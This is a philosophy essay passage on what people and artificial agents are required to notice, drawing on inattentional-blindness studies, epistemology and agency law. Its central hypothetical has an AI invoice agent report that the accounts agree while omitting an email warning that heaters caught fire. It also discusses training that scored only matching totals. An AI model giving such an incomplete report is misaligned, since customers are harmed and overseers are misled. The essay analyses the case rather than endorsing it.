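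Cohen, whom Flores and Woodard quote, objects that to require people to seek further evidence is "to conflate rationality with curiosity". Flores and Woodard answer that there is no sharp boundary between responding to evidence and gathering it, since gathering can consist in just keeping one's eyes and ears open. If they are right, Cohen can't easily hold that people are rationally required to respond to what they attend to but never required to attend to anything.

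They also suggest that the duty may be *imperfect*, like a duty to give to charity, so that a person can decide for herself how to fulfil it. Such a duty would require her to look further but wouldn't specify where. This suits Claire, who can choose which other sources to read, but not the lifeguard, who isn't free to choose whichever of the 220 selections she likes.

Simion once explained these cases by social roles, which would have answered the question of where to look. McGrath then imagined a society close to ours in which men's social role includes learning the results of sports matches. Matt doesn't care about sport and never checks the results. He doesn't seem to have done anything epistemically wrong, so Simion no longer thinks that roles explain how a failure to gather evidence can undermine a belief.

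Simion now appeals only to the evidence available to the person, as in her comparison of the village doctor with the city doctor. In another example, Margaret believes that climate change is a hoax because her neighbour and her cousin say so, and she changes the channel whenever the subject comes up. Simion thinks that Margaret's belief is unjustified if she lives in a city, where she has plenty of evidence that she should listen to experts, but not if she lives in a remote village where reliable people have taught her to distrust experts.

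This avoids the problem about Matt but makes the paint chemist harder to explain. He too has evidence that people should consult experts on subjects outside their field, so his belief about ulcers seems unjustified too. Simion may accept that. Flores and Woodard's suggestion would distinguish Matt from Margaret more simply, since she has taken a view about the climate and he may have none about the scores. But it wouldn't distinguish the chemist from the doctor, since both have a view about ulcers. The difference between those two still seems to depend on the doctor having patients.

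### Being spoken to, and keeping things in proportion

Goldberg proposes that a speaker who addresses somebody gives the hearer an obligation to pay attention. Anderson disputes this in *On What We Owe in Attention* (2022). If Goldberg is right, a sunbather who hears "You on the towel, help!" has a reason to attend to that swimmer before counting gulls, even if other sounds are louder. But people can address someone faster than she can listen, so a lifeguard with five people talking to her at once still needs to know which of them to hear first.

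Other philosophers have asked what makes a person's attention good or bad as a whole. Watzl, in *The Ethics of Attention*, calls for a field of study modelled on the ethics of belief. Gardiner argues that disproportionate attention can mislead even when every claim involved is true and well supported. A lifeguard who watches only the surfing class may have only true beliefs about the surfers but a badly distorted idea of how safe the beach is. More evidence isn't always the remedy. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, David Thorstad holds that avoiding mental clutter can be a good reason not to look for more.

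Attention is also easier to direct than belief, and Saint-Croix thinks this makes it a better place to look for epistemic duties. People can also train their attention. Birdwatchers learn to pick out a rare call in a noisy forest, and an oddly flat patch of water that most bathers would ignore may catch a trained lifeguard's eye. For her, the conspicuous sectors might more closely match the dangerous ones. Simion's ranking would then give a better answer, but only because somebody had trained her for the job.

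### Two gorillas

Training takes months to change what a person notices, but a task can change it within a minute. In *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris reported results from 192 people who watched a 75-second video. In the video, two teams of three, one in white and one in black, passed basketballs to their teammates. Each viewer counted one team's passes, and those given the harder task counted bounced and aerial passes separately. After about 45 seconds, either a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked across the scene for five seconds.

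Only 54 per cent of the viewers noticed the unexpected figure. The rate was 64 per cent for those with the easier count and 45 per cent for those with the harder one. The gorilla was black, and 58 per cent of those counting the black team's passes noticed it, compared with 27 per cent of those counting the white team's. A task can therefore make an unexpected thing easier to notice the more it resembles what the person is looking for.

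The participants in that experiment were not experts and had little reason to care about gorillas. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, which are small growths that may be cancerous. In the last set they had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists (83 per cent) did not report seeing it, although eye-tracking showed that twelve of those twenty had looked straight at its location. When the researchers showed them the image afterwards, all 24 could see the gorilla. None of 25 people without medical training noticed it during the search either, so expertise was not the reason the radiologists missed it.

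Radiologists can miss medically important findings as well as irrelevant ones like a gorilla, which they may be right to ignore. In *The Invisible Breast Cancer* (2021), Lauren Williams and colleagues asked 50 experienced radiologists to check a series of chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan also showed a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across, and two thirds of the radiologists missed it. In a follow-up study, 30 radiologists looked at the scans for a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3 per cent missed the mass. The two studies used different radiologists, but the gap is so large that the instructions probably account for most of it.

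Makaela Nartker and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to Visual Features in Inattentional Blindness*, asked people who said they had noticed nothing unusual to guess where the unexpected object had been, or what it looked like. As a group, they guessed better than chance. Some may have seen a little and been reluctant to say so. This weakens the claim that they saw nothing at all. But a radiologist who could guess correctly only when prompted would still not have mentioned the mass in her report.

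### When one duty uses up the ability another needs

It is hard to say whether the gorilla was available to the radiologists. It was large, and more than half of those who missed it looked directly at it, so it should come high in Simion's ranking. She also says that a person's passing features, such as biases and wishes, don't determine what type of cogniser that person is, and being in the middle of a search seems to be a passing feature. It would follow that the gorilla was part of the radiologists' evidence and that 20 of the 24 malfunctioned by not taking it up.

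Flores reads Simion more generously, so that facts unrelated to a person's present inquiry don't count as available to that person. This excuses the radiologists for missing the gorilla. It may also excuse those who missed the breast mass, since they were looking for lung nodules, and a patient would find that much harder to accept. One could avoid this result by saying that a radiologist's real inquiry is into the patient's health, whatever the request form specifies. But then we are using what she owed the patient to decide what was available to her.

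Carrying out a duty can reduce a person's ability to notice other things, so we cannot simply list everything her duties require her to notice and then cross off whatever her abilities don't allow. A radiologist with a duty to find nodules is less able, while searching for them, to notice a tumour beside them. Anyone who thinks that duties select the facts and capacities limit their number therefore has to measure a person's capacities while she is doing what her duties require.

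Suppose the beach manager tells the lifeguard to count the people on the inflatables in sector 2 during every sweep, and this takes up one of her three checks. The best she can do with the other two is watch the rip current and the end of the breakwater. She now covers 37 of the 57 emergencies instead of 45, and nobody is watching the deep water in sector 12. If a swimmer gets into difficulty there, the lifeguard could have seen him only by neglecting the count or one of the two more dangerous sectors. The manager who asked for the count seems more at fault than she is.

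## Views on which duties select and capacities limit

The beach manager can decide what the lifeguard should look for, but not how much she can take in. This suggests a combined view, on which duties select what an agent must notice and capacities limit how much. Simion starts from capacities and Goldberg from duties, but each comes close to holding this view.

### What Simion takes from roles

Simion compares a doctor and a layperson who hold the same medical belief and haven't heard of new research showing that the data don't support it. She thinks only the doctor's belief has lost its justification, and she explains this by what doctors are for. Doctors treat ill people, and do it more successfully if they keep up with research. Their success helps explain why societies go on having doctors, much as pumping blood helps explain why animals have hearts. A doctor who doesn't keep up is therefore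 failing at part of what it is to be a doctor.

To fit this into her account of evidence, Simion lets a person's role determine what type of cogniser they are. Doctors should know about recent developments in their field, so those developments count as available to them, within reasonable limits on the kind and amount of information and on their surroundings. This reverses her usual order of explanation, in which Alice should notice the table because it is available to her. Capacities matter here only through the "reasonable" limits, and Simion doesn't explain what makes a limit reasonable.

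Simion does defend the allowance against an objection much like the one she raised against Goldberg. In the objection, a country's racially discriminatory laws require judges to disregard Black witnesses. Simion replies that this is a bad social norm, not an epistemic one, because it conflicts with the proper working of the judges' minds. So a role can add to what a person must take in but can't cancel what a healthy mind would take in anyway.

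This allowance belongs only to the account in Simion's book. She has since stopped relying on roles because of McGrath's example of Matt, who ignores the sports results.

### What Goldberg takes from abilities

Goldberg gives several reasons why the imperious boss's demand is illegitimate, including that it cannot be met and that it would violate labour laws. He does not include ability in his general list of constraints on legitimacy, and he admits that he has no precise test. In a second version, the boss expects every worker to know absolutely everything about running the business efficiently. Goldberg says that this is illegitimate *if* it is unreasonable, unwarranted or arbitrary, and does not mention ability. The text therefore supports the claim that he would exclude demands nobody could meet, but only through an example, not as a principle.

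Capacities also affect what people may expect of one another in Goldberg's technocratic society. Its members owe it to one another to follow expert opinion *insofar as they have access to it*. A villager who cannot get a newspaper has not failed in this duty, even though ordinary humans elsewhere can read one. This limit depends on the person's own surroundings and is close to what Simion means by availability.

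None of this exempts the lifeguard whose sight has failed. Simion and Goldberg both limit duties by capacities, but not by *her* capacities.

### Starting from what people need from one another

In her review of Simion's book, Flores asks why someone who accepts the role of doctor should not also accept the role of potential informant, which everybody has because others may need to ask them things. Epistemic norms could be the duties of that role. Flores also sketches a more thorough reversal of Simion's account. People need to know whom they can rely on for knowledge, so they take an interest in the parts of the mind whose function is to produce it. As in Simion's account, the function sets a standard, but the standard matters because we depend on one another rather than because knowledge helps us survive. Flores adds that the need for good informants may have helped to create these capacities,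 since people develop them partly by growing up among others who expect to learn from them.

Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, makes a similar argument about the concept of belief. Suppose you are deciding whether to reason with somebody. She has to be present and able to hear you, and you have to be able to tell that she is likely to respond sensibly in the time you have. But we also describe people's beliefs to third parties, who have other purposes and more or less time. If we leave out whatever is peculiar to your situation, we are left with her *capacity* to revise her attitude rationally when she gets evidence. Distraction or a strong wish can mask this capacity without destroying it. So our interests select the capacity, and its function determines what counts as success.

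Flores writes about revising beliefs, but the distinction suits the two lifeguards well. Distraction masks one lifeguard's capacity to see swimmers, whereas the other has lost hers. The proposal is less helpful about which facts a person should notice. Our interest in informants with good eyesight doesn't settle whether someone with good eyesight should be watching the swimmers or the gulls.

Fleisher's *Epistemic Practices* identifies epistemic norms with the internal rules of social practices. Such a practice must aim at things like truth and knowledge, and its rules must promote them well enough. Practices can also give people specialised roles. Every hockey player should know how to pass and shoot, but making saves is the goaltender's job. Fleisher thinks the rules apply to anyone who takes part, whether or not she cares about them. If someone joins a bowling league only to please a friend,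 the other players can still judge her bowling. Likewise, the rules of lifeguarding still apply to a bored lifeguard.

Fleisher takes capacities into account when asking whether a practice is good enough to generate real norms. A practice can fail because different rules would do significantly better and its members are in a position to know this, or because nobody could consistently follow its rules. Fleisher can use the first test to answer Simion's example of a society in which people distrust victims of assault, as long as its members could find out that believing victims would bring them more knowledge. But both tests assess the practice as a whole. People can follow a rule that goaltenders should watch the puck, so the rule passes the second test, and neither test exempts a particular goaltender who has something in his eye.

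### Four rules

For an agent in a given situation, let D be the set of facts her duties make relevant and C the set of facts the relevant agent can notice. There are four simple rules for what she must notice.

- The *duty rule*: her required awareness is D.
- The *capacity rule*: her required awareness is C.
- The *overlap rule*: her required awareness is D ∩ C, the facts that belong to both sets.
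- The *extended rule*: her required awareness is D ∩ C, and if part of D lies outside C, she has a further duty to deal with that part by training, getting help, warning others or refusing the task.

Suppose the swimmer is waving from sixty metres out, a girl at the foot of the half-blind lifeguard's chair is crying that her brother has gone missing, and a radio nearby is playing a song. D contains the swimmer's waving and the girl's news. C contains the girl's news and the song, if we go by what the lifeguard herself can notice. The duty rule requires her to notice the swimmer and the girl, the capacity rule requires her to notice the girl and the song, and the overlap rule requires her to notice only the girl. The extended rule requires her to notice the girl and to do something about being unable to see far enough.

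The overlap rule's result depends on who "the relevant agent" is. If we measure C by a normal lifeguard's abilities, C includes the swimmer's waving, and the overlap rule gives the same result here as the duty rule. The comparison below therefore measures C by what the individual could notice from where she is if she paid attention.

The overlap rule also needs an addition for cases like the twelve sectors. All twelve are in both D and C, but the lifeguard can check only three in a sweep. She presumably has to notice the part of the overlap that matters most to her duty.

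The table shows what each rule implies about the fact that someone is in trouble or, in the employee's case, that some invoices are false.

| | Duty rule | Capacity rule | Overlap rule | Extended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive lifeguard | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Lifeguard with failed sight | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required, but she must act on any sign that her sight is failing |
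| Sharp-eyed sunbather | Not required | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Sunbather behind the dune | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Lifeguard who has not slept | Required | Only if an effort would have been enough | Only if an effort would have been enough | The same, but she should have said she was unfit |
| Off-duty doctor on an aeroplane | Only if she has a duty to the passenger | Required | Only if she has a duty to the passenger | Only if she has a duty to the passenger |
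| Employee in a post beyond his ability | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required, but he should say he can't do the job |

The entries for the sunbathers assume that nobody has a general duty to look out for distant strangers. If people do have that duty, every rule implies that the sharp-eyed sunbather should have noticed the swimmer. Only the duty rule implies that the man behind the dune should have noticed too, which is a reason to doubt that rule, since he couldn't see the water.

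Alice is a problem for every rule except the capacity rule, since no duty seems to make the table in front of her relevant. One could reply that, as a potential informant, she owes it to others to know what is in plain view. Another reply draws on Flores, who thinks an attitude can fall short of an epistemic standard even if the believer is not subject to any "ought". Flores has in mind animals such as bees, which plausibly have beliefs but are not appropriate targets of praise or blame. Alice is an ordinary adult, so she isn't exempt for that reason, but it may still be enough to say that her mind worked badly, without adding that she broke a requirement.

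### Three harder cases

The lifeguard who has not slept was up all night with a sick child. By three in the afternoon she is looking at the water but taking in very little, and a swimmer goes under in front of her. If she could have noticed him with effort, all four rules require her to notice him. If she was too tired even for that, the overlap rule no longer requires it, and she could have reduced what she had to notice still further by staying up a second night. That is hard to accept, but the extended rule makes it less odd, because she knew in the morning that she hadn't slept and should have told the manager then.

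As with the exhausted surgeon, many people will want to say that exhaustion only excuses the lifeguard. Simion can say this, since she counts it as a failure when a tired person misses a cup in plain view. A defender of the extended rule would have to measure C by what the lifeguard could do when rested. That seems reasonable for tiredness, which passes, but a lifeguard whose sight has permanently failed has no better condition to measure by.

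In the second case, a doctor on her way to a holiday is watching a film. Across the aisle, a man has turned grey, is sweating and keeps rubbing his left arm. She could easily tell that he may be having a heart attack, so the capacity rule requires her to notice. Under the other rules, it depends on whether she has a duty to him. Simion's account of roles doesn't settle this. Knowing what those signs mean is still part of a doctor's role when she is on holiday, but a role can determine what someone must know without determining whom she must watch. She plausibly has to recognise a heart attack if somebody asks her to look at the man, but it isn't plausible that she has to watch the other passengers.

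If a flight attendant asks whether there is a doctor on board and the doctor stands up, she has taken on a task, and D grows to include the man's condition. The rules then give the same result for whatever she can detect without equipment, but they still differ about what only a blood test would show. The duty rule seems to require her to notice that too, unless Goldberg's limits on legitimate expectations exclude it. The extended rule requires her to say what she can't determine and ask for help from the ground.

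In one case, a firm puts a conscientious warehouse clerk in charge of checking its accounts for fraud. He can't follow the ledgers, and he misses a series of false invoices. An ordinary accountant would have caught them, so the firm's demand is unlike those of the boss in Goldberg's example, and its owners seem entitled to expect whoever does the job to catch fraud. Goldberg mentions that a school can dismiss a teacher who is incompetent in his subject. But it is less clear that the manager who appointed the clerk, knowing he had no training, can complain to him about the invoices.

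Simion notes in a footnote that a doctor who breaks some of the role's norms is still a doctor, just as a diseased heart is still a heart, but someone with no medical degree and no understanding of medicine isn't a doctor at all. If the clerk is that incompetent, perhaps he isn't an auditor and the role's norms don't apply to him. A mediocre auditor would then be required to notice more than a hopeless one. Simion may be right about what makes someone a doctor, but the owners are relying on the clerk whether or not he counts as an auditor, and that seems to be enough to give him some duty towards them.

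### What the further duty involves

An agent can carry out the further duty in four ways. Training brings more facts into C. Getting help doesn't change her abilities, but ensures that somebody else can notice what she can't. Warning people lets them stop relying on her or make other arrangements. Refusing the task removes the facts from D, at least for her.

The remedies for a lifeguard's limited capacities are not interchangeable. If there is no other lifeguard within fifty miles, one with poor sight may be better than none, and she should warn the bathers and stay. A sleepless lifeguard can't fix the problem by training before the afternoon. If people are already in the water, she has to wait until someone takes over before she leaves, because refusing the task removes her duty to watch without making the swimmers any safer.

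A distinction that Fleisher takes from Ernest Sosa helps to separate two questions about the employee. In basketball, whether a player should shoot depends partly on how likely she is to score, given her abilities. Once she decides to shoot, we can judge the shot itself by how well she aimed and timed it. A good shot can be a bad choice, and an unsuccessful one a good choice. The clerk may likewise have made a bad choice in accepting the post, even if he then checks the ledgers as carefully as he can. Fleisher uses the distinction for a puzzle about inquiry, not for jobs, but it explains why "he did his best" is a poor answer to somebody who asks why he took the job. (It is a better answer if the firm gave him no choice.)

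The main difficulty is that the further duty itself requires a person to notice that part of D lies outside C. The sleepless lifeguard knows this, but the one with failed sight does not, because the disease came on gradually. The clerk may not know it either, since someone who can't follow a ledger may be unable to tell that he hasn't followed it. By the overlap rule, a person doesn't have to notice a gap in her abilities if she can't, so the further duty seems not to apply to the people who most need it.

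One could apply the extended rule again and say that anyone who might have gaps they can't detect themselves should arrange for someone else to check. Lifeguards would have regular eye tests, which they can book without suspecting that anything is wrong. The clerk could ask an accountant to check a sample of his work. Such checks are sensible for known kinds of failure, but people can't arrange tests for every weakness they might have. Beyond some point, either the responsibility passes to whoever assigns the work and is better placed to see who can do it, or there is nothing more that anyone should have done.

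### Whether this rescues duties or concedes the limit

A defender of duties can explain the further duty within the duty-based view. Goldberg includes certain competences, having consulted experts, and particular inquiries among the things people legitimately expect of one another. Swimmers are entitled to expect a lifeguard to be able to see, as well as to report what she sees. The capacity rule offers no comparable explanation. A sunbather with weak eyes doesn't have to buy glasses to watch the swimmers, even if he and the lifeguard see equally badly. Simion could say that his eyes ought to work better too, but this would be just as true of the lifeguard's eyes if she had never taken the job, so it wouldn't explain why only the lifeguard has to correct her eyesight.

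The extended rule still implies that the lifeguard did not have to notice a swimmer she couldn't see. Testing this requires a case in which she has met every further duty. Suppose she passed an eye test in the spring, her next one is in the autumn, and her sight fails in July without any sign that she could have recognised. The duty rule implies that she still should have noticed the swimmer. On the extended rule, she did everything she was required to do.

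The extended rule seems closer to the truth here. Someone might agree that the lifeguard did everything she could at every stage and still insist that she should have noticed. They may only mean that a lifeguard *ought to be able* to see swimmers, which was Chrisman's point about clocks and shoelaces. The swimmer's family can accept that and still ask whether the people who run the beach should test lifeguards' eyesight more often.

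Goldberg might answer with an example he adapts from Meeker. Government scientists declare a drug safe after missing, through no fault of theirs, a paper that raised a serious concern about it. Goldberg thinks their verdict is unjustified because they should have been aware of certain considerations. If we accept his description of the case, it shows that people can fail to meet a requirement without being to blame. But the scientists could have read the paper, so the case doesn't show that a requirement can still apply to people who have no ability to meet it.

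### Whether greater ability creates greater duty

On the capacity rule, anyone whose abilities improve has more to notice. A sunbather who puts on better glasses can see more of the swimmers and gulls, and so must notice more of both. On the overlap rule, if an agent's duties stay the same while her abilities improve, what she must notice can grow but never shrink. Two lifeguards may both have a duty to look out for a swimmer, but if only the one with exceptional eyesight can see him, only she has to notice him. Once she can notice everything her duties cover, further abilities, such as being able to hear bats, don't add to what she must notice.

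None of this shows that ability creates *duty*, which would require D itself to grow because C does. We expect more of the doctor on the aeroplane than of the passenger in the next seat, but if the man across the aisle collapses, both may have the same duty to do what they reasonably can for someone in danger. The doctor has more to notice because she can tell more from looking at him. It is doubtful that either has a duty to study his face before he collapses.

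Fleisher's hockey example supports the same view. A forward who is better than the goaltender at stopping pucks doesn't become responsible for the saves. His ability is a good reason for the coach to put him in goal, but the saves become his job only once the coach does so.

It can also matter that nobody else is able to help. If the sharp-eyed sunbather is alone on the beach with one swimmer and no lifeguard, he seems to have more reason to look up now and then than he would in a crowd. His eyesight is the same in both cases, but the swimmer depends on him more when nobody else is there. That dependence would not require a blind man to see the swimmer, but it might give him a reason to tell the swimmer beforehand that nobody will be watching.

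## What sets the standard for an artificial agent given a task

An artificial agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools, with some freedom in how it does so. People choose its task and, to a large extent, what it can detect, whereas the lifeguard did not choose her eyesight and the beach manager could not improve it.

Suppose the accounts department of a chain of shops asks an artificial agent to reconcile last month's supplier invoices with its purchase orders and list any discrepancies. The agent runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large number of examples to process and produce text. One invoice is £1,200 lower than the order, so the agent searches the department's mailbox for an explanation and copies an email into the text that the model processes at each step. In it, the supplier's engineer explains that the £1,200 is a refund for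 forty electric heaters with a faulty cable. He adds that three heaters have already caught fire and that the shops should stop selling them. The agent records the refund and reports that the accounts agree. It doesn't mention the fires, and the shops go on selling the heaters.

The warning was in the agent's working text, just as light from the swimmer reached the inattentive lifeguard's eyes. But only the refund affected what the agent did, so by the definition of noticing used for people, it noticed only the refund. Whether such systems have beliefs is disputed, but this definition requires only that information can affect what they do. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which applies the law on human agents to artificial ones, notes that it is unclear how to determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know". Experiments may help determine what it knows, but what it should know depends on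 the standard we choose.

### Five benchmarks

In a harder version of the case, nobody writes that the heaters are dangerous. The mailbox contains forty refund notes from different shops, and the danger is clear only to someone who compares them and finds that the same cable scorched each time. The table shows, for each of five benchmarks, whether the agent should have noticed the danger.

| Benchmark | Engineer's email | Forty refund notes |
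|---|---|---|
| The wording of the task | No | No |
| The purpose behind the task | Yes, if it includes keeping customers safe | Perhaps, on the same condition |
| A competent human in the same job | Yes | Probably not |
| Other current systems | Yes, if they would detect it | Yes, if they would detect it |
| What this system could have detected with the time and computing allowed | Yes, if it could do so while reconciling | Depends on how much computing it had |

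The *wording* of the task covers invoices, orders and discrepancies, but not fires. If the wording sets the standard, everyone knows beforehand what to expect of the agent. But people rarely put everything they want into an instruction. The accounts department would certainly want to know about the fires, but nobody thinks of fires when asking for a reconciliation. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), computer scientists call the gap between a programmer's true preferences and the objective the programmer specifies the *value alignment problem*.

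Agency law interprets instructions to human agents according to their purpose. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* gives an example in which you tell your assistant at three in the afternoon that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and then you pick up the phone. The assistant pays $150 for an overnight courier, although others charge $100 and $75. He probably has the authority to spend that much, because a reasonable person in his position could believe that you would agree. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that the law recognises this *implied authority* because agents often have to act without complete instructions.

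However, the courier was a means to what you had asked for, while the fire warning does not help reconcile the accounts. The warning is relevant only to a wider purpose, such as running the shops without injuring anyone. Almost anything in the mailbox might bear on a purpose that wide, including a colleague's resignation or a complaint about the car park. The purpose explains why the fires matter, but not how far the agent should have looked for other things that matter.

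A *competent human* clerk would stop at the words about fire and tell somebody. He probably wouldn't compare forty refund notes while matching hundreds of invoices, but it isn't obvious that his limits should apply to a system that can process all forty in seconds. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, use the term "anthropomorphic mistake" for uncritically taking human beings as the standard for how much blame an artificial agent's conduct deserves. One could make a similar mistake about what an artificial agent must notice. A human standard may also be hard to apply in practice because, as Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents*, people often don't record human performance. Presumably no firm knows how many warnings its clerks overlook.

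Comparing the agent with *other current systems* avoids that problem, since we can give them all the same mailbox. But Herbosch thinks that one system seldom outperforms another at everything, so the comparison may depend on which emails we choose. He also denies that a developer is negligent just because a competitor's system does better. Doing as well as everyone else isn't always enough, either. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. This was common practice, but it still breached the duty of care. If every invoice agent on the market ignored warnings about fires, the shops' customers could fairly complain about every agent.

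A fairer test of *what this system could have detected* is whether the agent detects warnings while it is reconciling invoices, with the computing power it had that day. If the agent were instead given the same text and asked whether any product in it is dangerous, a correct answer would show that it has the general ability, but the question changes the task. Similarly, the radiologists could all see the gorilla once somebody showed them the image.

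### Abilities that somebody chose

Simion compares a person with others of the same cognitive type. She had trouble saying which type a blind lifeguard belongs to, but human beings at least have a normal range of eyesight and memory. An artificial agent belongs to no such natural kind. We could compare the invoice agent with everything that runs on the same language model, with all accounting software, or with copies that have the same tools and instructions, and each comparison may give a different answer. The shops might even propose the kind "agents set up to look only at amounts", but that would define the kind by the failure in question, as with George and the kind "people who cannot believe women".

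People's abilities tend to occur together. If a clerk can trace a missing penny through ten thousand entries, we can assume that he understands a sentence warning of a fire. We can't safely assume the same of an artificial agent, because its abilities can be uneven in ways that no human's are. It may know far more about electrical cables than any clerk and still leave that warning out of its report.

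A human agent's abilities are more or less fixed in the short term, but an artificial agent's users can often buy it more ability. *Governing AI Agents* notes that reasoning has improved dramatically in models that use more computing while they work on a problem. What a system could have detected is therefore undefined until someone sets a limit on its computing, and we still need to know how high that limit should have been.

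A rule from negligence law helps here. Under the *Learned Hand test*, named after an American judge, someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a second pass through the emails, looking only for safety warnings, costs 5p for each batch of invoices. One batch in 100,000 contains a serious warning that the agent would otherwise miss, and the second pass would catch half of these. If a missed warning causes an average loss of £200,000, the pass prevents an expected loss of

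1/100,000 × 1/2 × £200,000 = £1 per batch,

which is twenty times what it costs. If the average loss were only £2,000, the pass would save 1p and wouldn't be worth buying. (The figures are invented.) This test makes the required ability depend on what is at stake for other people, so it is not a measure of capacity alone.

The combined view needs some such addition because, under the overlap rule, the accounts department could reduce what the agent had to notice just by halving the agent's computing budget. The sleepless lifeguard could likewise reduce what she had to notice by staying up a second night. The extended rule makes the lifeguard deal with the gap in her abilities, but in the invoice agent's case, the people who can deal with the gap are the ones who created it.

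Developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do after training, and a shop that buys a finished product can usually choose only its instructions, tools, budget and supervision. Even so, the shop has more control over its agent's abilities than a beach manager has over a lifeguard's eyesight.

### Functions that come from design and training

Simion explains the function of our minds by how they helped our ancestors. A language model has no ancestors in this sense, but its training is similar in structure. Developers repeatedly adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. An ability can therefore be present in the finished model because it led to good scores during training. The etiological theory could treat producing those scores as the ability's function.

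The theory also requires that the effect benefited the organism, and it is hard to say what benefits a program. Simion could count the benefit to the program's users, as she counts the benefit to patients when she explains what doctors are for.

A more serious difficulty is that design and training can give the agent different functions. Suppose the developers wanted an agent that reports anything important, but in training they scored it only on whether the totals matched. An agent that records the £1,200 and leaves out the fires is working properly by the standard its training selected for, but malfunctioning by the standard its designers intended. A related problem arises in the law of defective products. Herbosch explains that flawed training data counts as part of the agent's *design* if the product is defined to include its training. If the product is only the finished system, the data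 is more like a faulty component, and the flaw is a *manufacturing* defect.

Suppose the developers only ever wanted matching totals. The agent then works properly by both measures when it ignores the fires, and Simion's account gives no reason to say it should have noticed them. Developers could lower the standard for an agent by wanting less from it, but nobody can do this with human minds, because nobody chose what they are for.

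Simion could reply that anything that takes in information and draws conclusions has at least a minor epistemic function, whatever else its makers wanted from it. That would support a requirement to get the refund right, but it is less clear that it would support a requirement to pick out the mentions of fires from everything else in the mailbox. It seems more natural to say that the developers should have built an agent that reports such things, because customers could get hurt. But that is a claim about what the developers owe to people, the kind Goldberg would make.

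### Whether the agent itself owes anything

Goldberg distinguishes demands from predictions by whether we keep them after they are disappointed. If the invoice agent keeps missing warnings, the accounts department will presumably stop relying on it, change its instructions or replace it. The department may also complain, but to the company that sold the agent. This suggests that the legitimate expectation is one people have *of* other people, *about* the agent.

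Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give a more detailed account of what those people owe. They call an agent *minimal* if it has states such as beliefs and intentions, and can reason and act on its own. A *moral* agent can also recognise moral reasons and act on them, an ability they call moral control. Autonomous machines are usually thought to be minimal agents at most. Such a machine can still *emulate* moral control by acting as if it responded to moral reasons. It has a *control gap* if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate.

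The duty of moral control is the duty to prevent or close such gaps. For machines, it falls on "enablers", including designers, engineers, manufacturers and regulators. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call it a second-order duty because it requires someone to ensure that an agent can meet its first-order obligations. It therefore resembles the lifeguard's further duty to have her eyes tested, except that someone other than the agent carries it out.

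Enablers can close a gap in four ways. They can turn the machine into a moral agent, if that is possible, or give human operators meaningful control over it. They can also reduce the risk it poses by adding technical safeguards or restricting where people use it. For the invoice agent, they might have a clerk look through the emails it used, add a filter that flags any mention of injury or fire, or keep safety correspondence out of that mailbox. Keeping the correspondence out would leave the agent with nothing to notice, but customers would be safer only if somebody else read it.

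An advantage of this account is that the enablers can be at fault before anything goes wrong. The gap existed on the day the department started using the agent, even if the first dangerous product appeared a year later. The enablers are indirectly to blame for any accident that a gap leads to.

The account is less clear about the agent's own obligations. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that some mistakes due to a control gap violate first-order obligations "that the artificial agent has". But a minimal agent cannot respond to moral reasons, so it is hard to see how it could owe anybody anything. Perhaps they mean only that a machine ought to behave as an agent with those obligations would, in the same sense that Chrisman's clock ought to strike on the quarter hour although it owes nothing to the people who hear it.

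Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also still need a benchmark. They hold that a gap exists when an agent poses more risk than is acceptable for its type, and they leave the acceptable level to depend on the context. Their critics Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke took them to imply that a machine is acceptable once it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny this, because the standard for machines may well be higher. We might forgive a tired clerk's lapse as part of being human, but not a machine's error that its makers could have prevented.

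### What the law expects a human agent to notice and report

Lawyers have long asked what someone who acts for another person should know. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of United States law that courts often cite, sets out their answers. It calls the person who gives the task the *principal*.

Section 8.08 requires agents to act with the "care, competence, and diligence normally exercised by agents in similar circumstances", as *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* reports. An agent with special skills or knowledge must act with care that matches them. Under section 8.11, which *Governing AI Agents* quotes, an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that he knows or should know. This applies to facts that he knows the principal would want and to facts that are material to his duties.

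A human clerk who read the engineer's email would therefore have to report the warning about the fires. The fires have little to do with reconciling invoices, but he would know that his employer would want to hear about them. If he skimmed the email for the figure and missed the warning, he arguably should have known, because a clerk of normal competence would have noticed it. These rules are close to the combined view, since the employer's wishes help determine which facts the clerk must notice, and normal competence limits how much he must notice.

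The provision on special skills is harder to apply to a language model. If the clerk used to be a fire-safety engineer, one might expect him to recognise the pattern in the refund notes. A language model has "built-in knowledge" about cables, medicine, tax and nearly everything else. If all of that counted as special knowledge, an invoice agent would have to meet the standards of every profession, which is far more than someone asking for a reconciliation could reasonably expect. A better rule would count only the knowledge that the developer advertises or the user relies on.

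A separate rule decides when the law treats the principal as knowing what the agent knows. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, gives the example of Isabella, an art collector who hires Bernard to buy land for a museum. Bernard learns that Maisie has an unrecorded claim on the land but doesn't tell Isabella. If the law attributes his knowledge to Isabella, she takes the land subject to Maisie's claim. DeMott thinks the rule exists partly because agents may keep quiet about facts their principals would rather not know. The same reason would support applying the rule to a company that set up its invoice agent to leave out bad news.

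However, this rule covers fewer facts than section 8.11. According to a court quoted by the American Law Institute, it applies to what an agent "knows or has reason to know" if that knowledge is material to the agent's duties. The refund is clearly material, but the fires may not be, even though the clerk would still have to report them.

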